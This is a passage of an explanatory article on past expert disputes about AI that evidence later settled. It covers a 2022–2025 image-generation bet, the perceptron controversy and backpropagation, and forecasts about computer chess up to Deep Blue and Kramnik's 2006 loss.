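# Past expert disagreements about AI that later evidence settled

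## What it means for a disagreement about AI to be settled

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about which tasks machines could manage, which methods would work and how long progress would take. Many of those disagreements faded away or are still going. A proof, an experiment, a working system or a bet that came due settled a smaller number, and the cases below come from that group.

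A bet from June 2022 shows what it takes to settle a disagreement about AI. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions, or prompts. It often drew all the right objects but combined them wrongly. Given a prompt describing an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls guessing at the time that "a slightly better language model would solve most of" these errors. A reader called Vitor thought this was naive. Vitor believed that the program failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that truly fixing this looked "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence.

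That exchange was too vague to score, so the two operationalised it, meaning they turned it into a test with a stated measure, threshold and date. They chose five prompts, including the one about the fox and astronaut and one about a llama with a bell on its tail. On 1 June 2025, the best image program they could get access to would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Otherwise, Vitor would win the $100. The writer Gwern would judge if they disagreed.

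Alexander claimed victory after three months, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Edwin Chen, who ran a company that labels data for AI developers, had his staff grade the pictures, and they judged that Imagen got one of the five prompts right. In January 2024 they judged that DALL-E 3 got two right. On 1 June 2025 the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

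The bet differed slightly from the original disagreement. Alexander had first expected the errors to go away with "a few months of future research", which proved wrong, but the bet allowed three years. The threshold was also lower than it looks. Suppose a program draws any of the prompts correctly one time in ten, and each try is independent of the others. Its chance of producing at least one good picture in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so its chance of winning the bet by passing at least three of the five prompts is about 77%. GPT-4o did well enough that the low threshold didn't affect the result, but it would have mattered in a closer contest.

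### Networks, rules and tests

The "language model" in Alexander's guess is a kind of neural network, which is a program made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. People train such a system rather than program it in the usual sense. Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that they collect a representative sample of inputs paired with the right outputs, and a procedure adjusts the weights whenever the network gives the wrong output. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed a small example, the Mark I Perceptron, in the late 1950s. According to *Between the Booms*, a history of the field in Communications of the ACM, it had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, and training strengthened some weights and weakened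 others until the outputs fitted the sample pictures better.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in a passage of text. A model that does this well enough can also answer questions and carry out tasks.

Connectionism is the approach that builds intelligence from networks like these, with connection strengths, or weights, learned from data. Symbolic AI builds it from explicit symbols and rules, usually written by people. A symbolic program for judging loans might contain a rule that an applicant with three missed payments gets no loan. A network for the same job would learn from thousands of past loans, and nobody could point to the weight that holds the rule about missed payments. The two approaches do not cover the whole field. According to Communications of the ACM, the later turn towards probability and statistics, which the dominant methods of the 1960s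 to 1980s had not used, did not at first come from neural networks.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. The five prompts were a very small benchmark. A benchmark score is useful mainly as evidence of how well a system would do on problems outside the benchmark. That depends on generalisation, which means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. A network can instead memorise its training examples, and then it does well on those and badly on anything new.

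Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, made this complaint about the bet in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won but denied that the win showed any mastery of compositionality, the ability to understand or produce new wholes by combining known parts according to their roles. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have been included in the training data, perhaps with pictures made to match. Marcus gave GPT-4o a new prompt with five odd characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and it failed all four times.

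Alexander answered in *Open Thread 390* that GPT-4o also handled new prompts about as hard as the original five. Marcus had reported one himself, in which a nightclub scientist had to hold a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. Memorisation is therefore a weak explanation for the win. But the failures on harder scenes were also real, and Alexander's own victory essay includes one. Five prompts were too few to show how far the ability extended.

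### How disputes end

A dispute can stop without anyone having shown who was right. Scholars of science call the end of a controversy its closure, and a standard work on it is the collection that Engelhardt and Caplan (1987) published as *Scientific Controversies*. It deals with public quarrels such as those over nuclear power and the supposed cancer drug Laetrile, in which ethical, economic and political interests were mixed up with the facts. Beder (1991), in *Controversy and Closure*, a study of a fight over Sydney's sewage, sets out the five kinds of closure that Engelhardt and Caplan distinguish:

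- Sound argument: the parties freely agree on an answer because they agree on the facts.
- Negotiation: the parties follow a procedure they all accept and live with the result, which may be a compromise that none of them thinks best.
- Consensus: opinion swings behind one position, for good reasons or bad.
- Force: an outside authority decides, or one side loses its funding.
- Loss of interest: people stop caring, and the question stays unanswered.

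For disputes about AI, it is enough to ask whether decisive evidence ended them, the parties negotiated an end, or one side left the field. People who leave because they lose interest or funding may keep their opinions, as many supporters of the perceptron did after the late 1960s. Consensus is harder to classify. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, whom Beder quotes, observed that "the weight of evidence might play no role at all" in reaching it, so one has to find out what produced it. In his own chapter in the collection, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), Beauchamp warns that the word "closure" covers both a final resolution and an ending that falls short of the truth.

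In the cases that follow, a claim counts as settled when evidence leaves informed people on both sides no reasonable way to keep disputing it as they first stated it. A dispute is partly settled when evidence settles one claim but not a related one, often about causes or meaning.

Sydney's sewage dispute illustrates why the other endings do not qualify. By the late 1980s the city's engineers and the politicians they answered to had agreed to pipe sewage further out to sea without treating it better, and the public seemed to have accepted the plan. Construction was well under way when almost a quarter of a million people came to a protest concert at Bondi Beach on Good Friday 1989. Something similar happened more slowly in AI. Olazaran describes a controversy that ended with neural networks rejected in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later.

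Some sociologists would object that decisive evidence, in the sense used here, never exists. Olazaran draws on Harry Collins, who argued that experiments alone cannot end a debate because a determined critic can always challenge how an experiment was run or interpreted. On this view, the winning side comes to look technically superior because the controversy has closed, so its superiority cannot explain why the controversy closed.

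Brian Martin, who studies scientific controversies, illustrates the point with a medical case. The chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that ten grams or more of vitamin C a day could control or ease cancer. Two controlled trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, were negative. On one reading, the trials refuted the claim, and all that remains to be explained is why Pauling would not give up. On the other, the Mayo researchers designed the trials around their own idea of how a cancer drug should work, and the dispute ended because the profession denied Pauling a platform and blocked further trials.

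A critic can always find something to challenge, but the challenge is weaker if both sides accepted the test before they knew the result. Pauling's side disputed the design of the Mayo trials, while Vitor had agreed to the five prompts. Even so, the results of the bet left some room for interpretation. In 2022 Alexander saw a bell on the llama's tail where Chen's graders saw something more like a globe, and in 2025 Gwern had to allow for a yellow tint before calling a basketball red. The two bettors had prepared for this by naming a judge. In a bet of this kind, the parties negotiate the procedure, and the evidence then determines the answer.

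### Possibility, date and method

People who argue about AI often fail to distinguish three kinds of claim: that a machine can do something at all, that a machine will do it by a certain date, and that a particular method will achieve it. Different evidence settles each kind.

| Claim | What decides it in favour | What decides it against |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: a machine can do the task | One machine that does it | A proof that no machine could |
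| Date: a machine will do the task by a given day | One machine that does it by then | The day passes without one |
| Method: a given method will achieve the task | A system that does it by that method, with no other essential ingredient | A proof that the method cannot; repeated failure only makes the claim less likely |

AI's failure to do a task by a predicted date doesn't show that the task is impossible for it. If the image bet had expired at the end of 2023, Vitor would have won, because Chen's team passed only two of the five prompts. (People trading on the outcome in prediction markets had given Alexander a 62% chance of winning by then.) Eighteen months later, a program could do the same task.

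The success of June 2025 settled the claims about possibility and date for those five scenes. It did not settle the claim about method. Alexander's original post, *My Bet*, was subtitled "AI Size Solves Flubs". Surge AI, Chen's company, also described the argument as a claim that more data and computation would fix most of the errors, in models that were bigger but "not fundamentally different".

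GPT-4o's image generator does not clearly fit that description. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) presents it as a new approach, different from the DALL-E 3 series. DALL-E was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and cleans it up step by step into a picture. OpenAI says the new generator is autoregressive, meaning it produces output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. It is also part of the same network that handles language.

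Alexander's supporters can argue that the redesign put a better language model in charge of the drawing, which is close to what he guessed in 2022. Sceptics can argue that the pictures improved because of the redesign, and that size alone had not been enough. Deciding between them would mean comparing the two designs at equal size, which the bet did not require. Vitor's idea that the task needs an internal model of the world is similarly unresolved. The task may never have needed one, or GPT-4o may have something that deserves the name. Five correct pictures are compatible with either explanation, so the dispute is only partly settled.

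### Four questions for every case

The cases differ a great deal in subject, but the same questions apply to each:

1. What did each side say beforehand?
2. What evidence decided the matter?
3. What stayed open?
4. What did the participants say afterwards?

Answering the first question requires statements made before the evidence came in, because otherwise it is easy to credit the winner with a sharper forecast than anyone made. The statements from 2022 show, for instance, that Alexander was right about the bet but too optimistic about the timing. Answering the last question requires carefully separating people's views on the result from their views on how their opponents behaved. Vitor conceded the bet but complained, with reason, about Alexander's conduct. Alexander apologised, admitting that he had shifted the terms slightly to suit the models' limits and had announced victory, withdrawn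 the claim and announced it again, all without consulting Vitor.

The disagreements that people remember as settled are not a random sample. The table above suggests that they overrepresent cases in which someone wrongly said that a machine would never do a task. Such a claim is refuted as soon as a machine does the task. If the claim is true, only a proof can settle it, and without one the dispute stays open and does not appear in any list of settled cases.

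An optimistic forecast about AI can be shown to be wrong once its date passes, but only if someone recorded the date and went back to check. In 2022, Vitor linked to an old comment in which, by Vitor's account, Alexander had expected language models with 100 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) by about that year. Few failed forecasts have an opponent who keeps a record of them. The image bet was also unusual because its terms required Alexander to publish the result whoever won.

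Hindsight also distorts the picture. Beder remarks that past disputes look fully settled from a distance because the conflict that continued is harder to see. Olazaran adds that researchers soon forget a controversy once it closes, and that the winning view comes to seem self-evident. So even if sceptics about AI were right as often as anyone else, we would expect them to lose most of the disputes that people remember as settled. Nine cases are also too few to support a statistical rule.

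## Could networks with more than one layer be trained?

The controversy that Olazaran studied began with the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of proofs about what perceptrons cannot do. Networks with an extra layer can do those things, but at the time nobody had a reliable way to train them, and Minsky and Papert guessed that adding layers would yield nothing interesting. Nobody showed that they were wrong until the mid-1980s, and by then most of the field had given up on neural networks.

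### The perceptron

The basic unit of a perceptron adds up evidence. Each input x is 1 (active) or 0, each has a weight w, and the unit outputs 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

and 0 otherwise, where θ is the unit's threshold. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, illustrate the rule with a seesaw that has seven marked places for pebbles. If the places have weights of −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the threshold is 0, the unit outputs 1 exactly when the seesaw tips to the right.

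In Rosenblatt's machines, a first stage usually computed simple features of the picture, and this unit took a weighted sum of those features rather than of raw pixels. Each feature depended on a limited number of pixels, typically chosen at random. Training changed only the weights leading into the final unit, so people describe the perceptron as having one layer, although signals pass through two stages.

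*A Revisionist History of Connectionism* (Berkeley, 1997) explains that the machine learned only when it made a mistake. If the output was 0 and should have been 1, the procedure slightly raised the weight of every active input and lowered the threshold. If the output was 1 and should have been 0, it did the opposite. In 1962 Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights gives the right output for every example, the procedure will find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

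Minsky and Papert thought people made too much of this theorem. A machine with finitely many possible settings could also find the right one by trying them all, so the important question was how fast the perceptron learned compared with this blind search. They reported that for some geometric tasks, the training time grew faster than exponentially with the size of the picture.

### What one layer cannot do

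For some tasks no set of weights exists, and then the theorem offers no help. The smallest example is exclusive-or, which means "one or the other but not both". A unit that computes it must output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is active. That puts four conditions on its weights and threshold:

- Neither input active, output 0: 0 ≤ θ
- Only the first active, output 1: w₁ > θ
- Only the second active, output 1: w₂ > θ
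- Both active, output 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. By the first condition, θ is not negative, so 2θ ≥ θ and therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no single unit can compute exclusive-or.

Minsky and Papert used similar reasoning on a more natural task, telling whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose that each feature depends only on pixels within a small region. They drew a long figure in two pieces, which a certain change at either end joins, but making both changes leaves it in two pieces. This is exclusive-or, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs. The perceptron classifies the original figure and the two figures with a single change correctly only if each change alone pushes the weighted sum over the threshold. No feature covers both ends, so the two increases add up when both changes are made, and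 the perceptron wrongly classifies that figure as being in one piece.

Their result about parity is more general. A parity unit outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are active, so exclusive-or is parity for two inputs. The university course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* formally state the theorem that a perceptron can compute the parity of n inputs only if at least one of its features depends on all n.

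To see why, suppose that no feature depends on more than k inputs. Rearranging the inputs doesn't change how many are active, so the weighted sum, averaged over every possible arrangement, still exceeds the threshold exactly when the number of active inputs, m, is odd. This average is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m rises from 0 to n, the right answer switches n times, so the polynomial has to cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a fixed level at most k times, so k must be at least n. On a 400-pixel camera like that of Rosenblatt's Mark I, some feature would have to take in all 400 pixels, which defeats the purpose of building a decision from small pieces of evidence.

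None of this rules out a network with another layer. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) describes a network that computes exclusive-or with one hidden unit, which lies between the inputs and the output. Both inputs connect to the hidden unit with weights of 1, and its threshold is 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are active. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives each input with a weight of 1 and the hidden unit with a weight of −2.

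| Inputs | Sum at hidden unit | Hidden unit | Sum at output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

A similar design computes parity for n inputs with n hidden units. The first comes on if at least one input is active, the second if at least two are, and so on. Their weights to the output unit alternate between +1 and −1, so the total is 1 for an odd number of active inputs and 0 for an even number. Every hidden unit depends on all n inputs, which is consistent with the parity theorem. The theorem limits what a perceptron can compute from features that each depend on only some of the inputs, but it doesn't show whether a training procedure could find the right weights for a hidden layer.

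### The proofs and the guess

Minsky and Papert's 1969 book pointed out, as Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledge, that a large enough hidden layer can recode the inputs so that the output unit can compute any function of them. But Rosenblatt's procedure could not train the hidden layer, because it requires the correct output for each unit it trains, and the examples give that only for output units. When the network's answer is wrong, the example doesn't show which hidden unit was at fault.

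Minsky and Papert had no theorem about whether networks with more than one layer could be trained. Near the end of *Perceptrons*, they wrote that they saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, to carry over to machines with many layers. They called this "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", but they considered explaining or rejecting it an important research problem and allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for such machines.

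The book contained proofs about single-layer networks and a guess, labelled as such, about networks with more layers. Many readers thought it had proved both. According to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, this misunderstanding set the field back by more than a decade. The length of the delay is guesswork, because nobody knows how soon a larger research community would have found a way to train hidden layers.

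### Backpropagation

The method that eventually worked is backpropagation. It first replaces the perceptron's all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve. With a hard threshold, a small change to a weight usually has no effect on the output at all, so it gives no clue about which way to adjust the weight. Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used the logistic function, y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the unit's total input x increases. Its slope at any point is y(1 − y). The weights start at small random values, because hidden units that began with identical weights would receive identical corrections and never come to do different jobs. Training then repeats four steps:

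1. Feed an example into the input units and compute the output of each layer in turn.
2. Give each output unit an error signal, (d − y) × y(1 − y), where y is what the unit produced and d is what it should have produced.
3. Work backwards to get an error signal for each hidden unit. Multiply the error signal of every unit it feeds into by the weight of the connection between them, add up the results, and multiply the total by the hidden unit's own y(1 − y).
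4. Change each weight by the error signal of the unit at its receiving end, times the output of the unit at its sending end, times a small constant that sets the learning rate.

Suppose an output unit produces 0.8 when the right answer is 0. Its error signal is (0 − 0.8) × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.128. A hidden unit with an output of 0.5 feeds into it through a weight of 3, so the hidden unit's error signal is −0.128 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.096. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight between the two units falls by 0.032, and the weight from any active input to the hidden unit falls by 0.048. Both changes push the output towards 0.

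The third step works out how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. The training data doesn't specify a correct output for a hidden unit, but the formula uses calculus to find how a small change in the unit's output would affect the final error. Each round of corrections is a small step in a direction that reduces the total error, a procedure called gradient descent. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward one.

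Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change increases the error even though better solutions exist elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues could not prove that this wouldn't happen, so they ran the method many times to see whether it did. It got stuck in two of hundreds of attempts to learn exclusive-or. One successful run took 558 passes through the four possible input patterns. The method also learned parity for up to eight inputs. In a run with four inputs, the hidden units came to count how many inputs were off, the mirror image of the design described above.

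The following year, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described two demonstrations in a short *Nature* paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. In one, a network had to tell whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical about its middle, a problem that also needs a hidden layer and that the 1985 report had covered too. The network learned to do this with just two hidden units, after 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows. The weights on each side of the middle settled into the ratio 1:2:4, with opposite signs on the two sides, so only a symmetrical row cancelled out exactly.

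In the other demonstration, which was new, a network learned the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian, that had the same structure and twelve people each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to name the relatives who fit. The researchers trained it on 100 of the 104 possible facts, and it got the other four right. After training, one hidden unit distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The inputs contained none of this information explicitly, since each person had a separate input unit.

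Only four facts were held out, but they did test generalisation, whereas in most of the 1985 experiments the network had trained on every possible case. The three researchers noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently developed variants of the method.

Rumelhart and colleagues ended the 1985 report by quoting the "sterile" passage and replying that they had "answered Minsky and Papert's challenge". Their procedure nearly always worked on the problems they tried, though they had no convergence theorem, the kind of result Minsky and Papert had imagined might prove them wrong. The results still refuted the guess as a claim about what was possible, because they showed that networks with hidden layers could learn tasks that no single-layer perceptron can do.

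### Why the field had already given up

By then, most AI researchers had considered the dispute over for years. Olazaran interviewed people involved in it in the United States in the autumn of 1989, and concluded that the controversy had closed against neural networks in the late 1960s without decisive technical evidence. In a later article in *Social Studies of Science*, Olazaran traced the "official" reading of the debate, that the field had to abandon neural networks, to the rise of symbolic AI as an established discipline with its own funding and authorities. Specialists still had considerable room to interpret the results differently. After neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history.

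Olazaran's finding that social forces closed this controversy is unsurprising, because Olazaran assumes that evidence alone never closes one. But the dates also support the finding. In 1969, Minsky and Papert themselves said it was an open question whether anyone could train several layers, and researchers left the field without waiting for an answer.

Researchers had some reasons to leave neural networks. Minsky and Papert reported that perceptrons usually did well on very simple problems but got worse quickly as the problems became harder, and that larger machines didn't help much. Symbolic AI had impressive programs to show, such as STUDENT, which solved algebra problems stated in a restricted form of English. Minsky described it at the time as understanding English. These results made networks look unpromising, but they were not evidence that hidden layers were untrainable. A few researchers,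 including James Anderson, Teuvo Kohonen and Stephen Grossberg, kept working on networks through the 1970s.

*One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) presents the rewritten history as a fairy tale in which symbolic AI, jealous of the military research money going to her sister, network research, sends Minsky and Papert to kill this Snow White. Papert admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research" and wrote that he and Minsky had thought network projects were wasting money and effort. But he denied that they had set out to kill the approach, and pointed out that more than half of their book, *Perceptrons*, consists of positive findings about what perceptrons can do.

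Minsky's own record also makes him an unlikely villain. Berkeley recounts that Minsky built an early learning machine out of network-like components with Dean Edmonds in 1951, wrote his doctoral dissertation on neural nets, and was still publishing theory about them in 1972. Rosenblatt died in 1971, so he could not give his side.

### The question of scale

Minsky and Papert did not accept that the new results had proved them wrong. In 1988 they reissued *Perceptrons* with an extra chapter, which Papert summarised in his essay. They objected that the recent work rested on "toy-sized problems", with no theoretical analysis to show that the networks would still perform well at a realistic size. Papert added that networks "scale very badly", and that connectionists had failed to read the original book as a warning about this. Minsky and Papert had indeed written in 1969 that no good could come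 of experiments that ignored limits that would appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up".

Papert's example was a network that needed 2,232 training steps (558 passes through four patterns) to learn exclusive-or, a trivial task. He asked whether people should be more impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly. He also noted that the task combines two easier ones, outputting yes for one-zero and outputting yes for zero-one, and that learning both in one network was harder than learning either alone. He and Minsky had proved that this added difficulty can be arbitrarily large for perceptrons. He thought connectionists should have to show that their new networks avoided the problem.

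This was a fair comment on the evidence available in 1988. Rumelhart and colleagues had written that they had not yet tried the method on many very complex problems, and that on small ones it sometimes found solutions that did not generalise properly. But Papert weakened his defence of the 1969 judgement when he wrote that the influential new demonstrations ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He meant that the revival was due to cultural fashion, not better hardware. If he was right about the computers, researchers could have tested the guess about extra layers within a year of the book's publication.

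The objection about scale took much longer to test. Bottou (2017), in the *Foreword* to a later reissue of the book, recalls that neural network research "died again" after its second period of popularity and came back two decades later as deep learning. The new networks were far larger. Their success at recognising objects in photographs, and later at handling language, showed that networks trained by backpropagation could keep improving as they grew, so the claim that they scale very badly was wrong as a general prediction.

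Minsky and Papert had also asked for a theory of which tasks a given kind of network can learn and what resources that takes. Large networks succeeded without one. Bottou suspected that deep learning was probably still missing something Minsky and Papert understood, and argued that asking about this was more useful than asking whether their book had killed perceptron research. The dispute is therefore partly settled. Networks with many layers can clearly be trained and are useful at scale, but their success on particular tasks does not explain when and why the training works.

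Minsky never conceded even the first part. In *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview recorded in January 2011, he called it a "false rumor" that a different way of training had overcome the limits. His example was counting the objects in a picture, which he said requires a machine with internal loops and is impossible for one that only passes signals from layer to layer. The 1985 parity networks do not refute this directly, because they counted active inputs rather than objects. But Rumelhart and colleagues had shown in 1986 that a network with loops, run for a fixed number of steps, is equivalent to a layered network with one layer for each step. For pictures of a limited size, enough layers can therefore replace the loops. Minsky's point still holds as a claim about how many layers the task needs and how hard they are to train.

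## Would computers beat the best players of chess and Go?

Around the time that Minsky and Papert guessed that extra layers would be sterile, Papert bet £250 that a computer would beat a chess master by 1978, and lost. The bet was part of a dispute that had begun in 1957. The sceptics were right that computers would take a long time to win, but wrong to doubt that they could.

### A champion within ten years

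On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic AI, told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Simon and Newell (1958) published the lecture, their joint work, as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The forecast had a clear outcome and a deadline, so anyone could check it in November 1967.

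These researchers cared about chess because they expected it to reveal how thinking works in general. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts, quotes a history of the period, according to which the young scientists believed the essence of great chess was also the core of human intellectual behaviour.

Chess programs at the time were weak. One from Los Alamos had beaten a beginner, but on a six-by-six board. In October 1960 a program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

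### What Dreyfus claimed

That defeat became famous because of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation where his brother worked, hired him to evaluate its AI work (Brey, 2001). His report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), compared AI researchers to alchemists whose early success with quicksilver convinced them that they could make gold.

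Later writers often exaggerate what Dreyfus said about chess. *MacHack Attack*, an article on chess.com, says he asserted that no program could defeat a ten-year-old. The anthropology blog CASTAC says he believed a computer could not beat even a child. Dreyfus's account of the 1960 game was about only one program. He wrote of the field, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", and added that the world championship was only two years away.

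Dreyfus also made claims about the future. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and put chess and Go in the one for games with exact rules but too many possibilities to work through. He thought digital computers could make only slight progress there, and that significant developments "must await computers of an entirely different sort", such as the brain.

Dreyfus argued from how people play. Simon had recorded a player thinking aloud. The player first noticed that an opposing rook was undefended, and only then worked through moves and replies. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". Good players consider fewer than 100 positions per move, so they can't find the undefended rook by checking every possibility. Dreyfus thought they sense it from the whole board, much as people are vaguely aware of a ticking clock until it stops.

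He thought a program could only count out possible moves one by one, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially. Programmers could add rules of thumb, or heuristics, for ignoring unpromising moves, but any such rule would sometimes discard the winning move. Rules for judging a position were also hard to write, because whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is attacking and whether a forced checkmate is coming, and each of those depends in turn on which pieces are in danger.

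Dreyfus concluded that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". But he immediately conceded that for chess this was only a practical objection, since a machine could in principle calculate every possibility. He had no proof that a digital computer could never be champion.

In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and lost in 37 moves. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, took credit for arranging the game and wrote that the program had "very roundly trounced" him. Simon remembered a closer game, and the Chessprogramming wiki quotes him as calling it "a real cliffhanger" between two woodpushers, or weak players. When a newsletter printed the game beside Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess, Dreyfus objected that he had stated a fact, not a prediction.

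The objection was fair about that sentence, but Dreyfus's forecast was still open to challenge. Papert asked whether Mac Hack counted as a "significant development". If it did, Dreyfus had put the boundary in the wrong place. Otherwise, the boundary might lie beyond most human players, in which case the researchers' hopes were not deluded.

Papert also complained that Dreyfus never considered the size of computers. Even if chess was too hard for the machines of the time, he argued, one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage it. This proved to be the most important point in the exchange. Papert's own later complaint about neural networks drew a similar reply.

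### Levy's bet

In November 1967 no computer was close to winning the world chess championship, so Simon and Newell were wrong about the date. The next summer David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher from Stanford, in a game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years.

In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls thinking that this was "utter nonsense". He offered to bet £500, more than half his yearly salary. They shook hands and wrote nothing down. Levy would collect if no program had defeated him by the end of August 1978. Four people eventually bet against him:

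- McCarthy, for £250.
- Donald Michie, the AI researcher who was hosting the party, for £250. In about 1974 he raised this to £500, with a side bet that any program to beat Levy would be one he had helped to develop.
- Papert, for £250. He first proposed a limit of five years, which Levy refused as unfair to him.
- Ed Kozdrowicki, who worked on a chess program called COKO, for £250.

Levy's confidence grew at first. In 1973 he dismissed the idea of a computer world champion as science fiction. By August 1977, after watching the program Chess 4.6 win a tournament, he was telling a reporter "I'd need odds the next time", according to Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977).

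The deciding match took place in Toronto in the late summer of 1978, against the improved Chess 4.7. Levy knew that the program was good at short tactics but could not calculate far ahead, so he checked for traps and made quiet moves whose purpose would appear only much later. He nearly lost one game but had 2½ points after three. In the fourth game he tried a sharp, risky opening to see what would happen, and the program won. He went back to quiet play in the fifth game and won the match 3½–1½, with no need for a sixth.

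Levy had won the bet but no longer held the view behind it. He wrote that his opponent was "very, very much stronger than I had thought possible" in 1968, and that now nothing would surprise him very much. In an Omni magazine interview, reprinted as Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he said he would once have called the idea of a computer world champion nonsense, but was now sure there would be one.

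McCarthy sent his cheque with a letter saying he did not mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy by the deadline, and was sorry that the real progress had come from "brute force", which examines huge numbers of positions without much understanding.

### How search beat Kasparov

A brute-force program combines a search with an evaluation function. The search generates the program's possible moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on to a chosen depth. The evaluation function then scores each position where the search stops. A simple one counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and subtracts the opponent's total from the program's. Better ones also account for king safety, the arrangement of pawns and many other features.

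The program then works backwards. It assumes that the opponent will always choose the move with the lowest score, and that it will choose the move with the highest score on its own turns. When it gets back to the current position, it plays the move with the best guaranteed result.

The computation needed to search ahead a given number of half-moves (turns by one player) depends on how many moves each position allows. Papert took 7 as a typical number for checkers, which programs already played well, and 30 for chess. The figure for Go is about 250.

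| Half-moves ahead | Checkers | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 900 | 62,500 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 810,000 | 3.9 billion |
| 6 | 117,649 | 729 million | 244 trillion |

Programs can avoid most of this work. Suppose that move A guarantees a score of +1. While examining move B, the program finds a reply that would reduce its score to −3. The opponent will choose that reply or one that is even worse for the program, so B cannot beat A, and the program can skip every other reply to B. This method, alpha-beta pruning, always gives the same result as the full search to the same depth. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, it can search six half-moves of chess by evaluating about 54,000 final positions instead of 729 million.

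Search also reduces the difficulty that Dreyfus saw in defining danger. A program that looks far enough ahead doesn't need a complete definition, because if a piece is in danger, the program will find moves that lead to its capture. Deep search can make up for a crude evaluation, which is why faster computers helped so much.

In March 1989, The Spectator reported Michie's hope that programs would remain vulnerable to Levy's style, which Levy described as doing nothing but doing it very well. That December, the program Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0, as he had predicted it would. Levy later said, "The program could just see too much."

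In 1984 a panel of experts still could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the top human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Hans Berliner, a prominent computer chess researcher, forecast in the late 1980s that it would happen within four years, which was too soon. Levy underestimated computers. Before world champion Garry Kasparov first played IBM's Deep Blue in 1996, Levy said he would stake his life on Kasparov being able to win all six games. Kasparov lost the first game, though he won the match 4–2.

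In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½. It used 480 chips built for chess and examined over 100 million positions a second. It also relied on human knowledge of chess, since its designers had put thousands of hand-picked features into its evaluation function and grandmasters had helped them prepare it. But it still found its moves by searching through possible sequences of play.

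Kasparov suspected human interference and asked for another match, which IBM refused. One narrow win left some room for argument about who was stronger, but later programs settled the question. In 2006 the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to a program running on an ordinary personal computer. Computers had become able to beat the best human players, almost thirty years later than Simon and Newell had predicted.

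### Go needed something learned

By then, researchers who had hoped to learn about intelligence from chess were looking elsewhere. In a May 1990 foreword, Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, wrote of the hope that Go would succeed where chess had failed and become the "Drosophila of artificial intelligence", a standard test organism like the fruit fly (Thompson's *ComputerChess History*).

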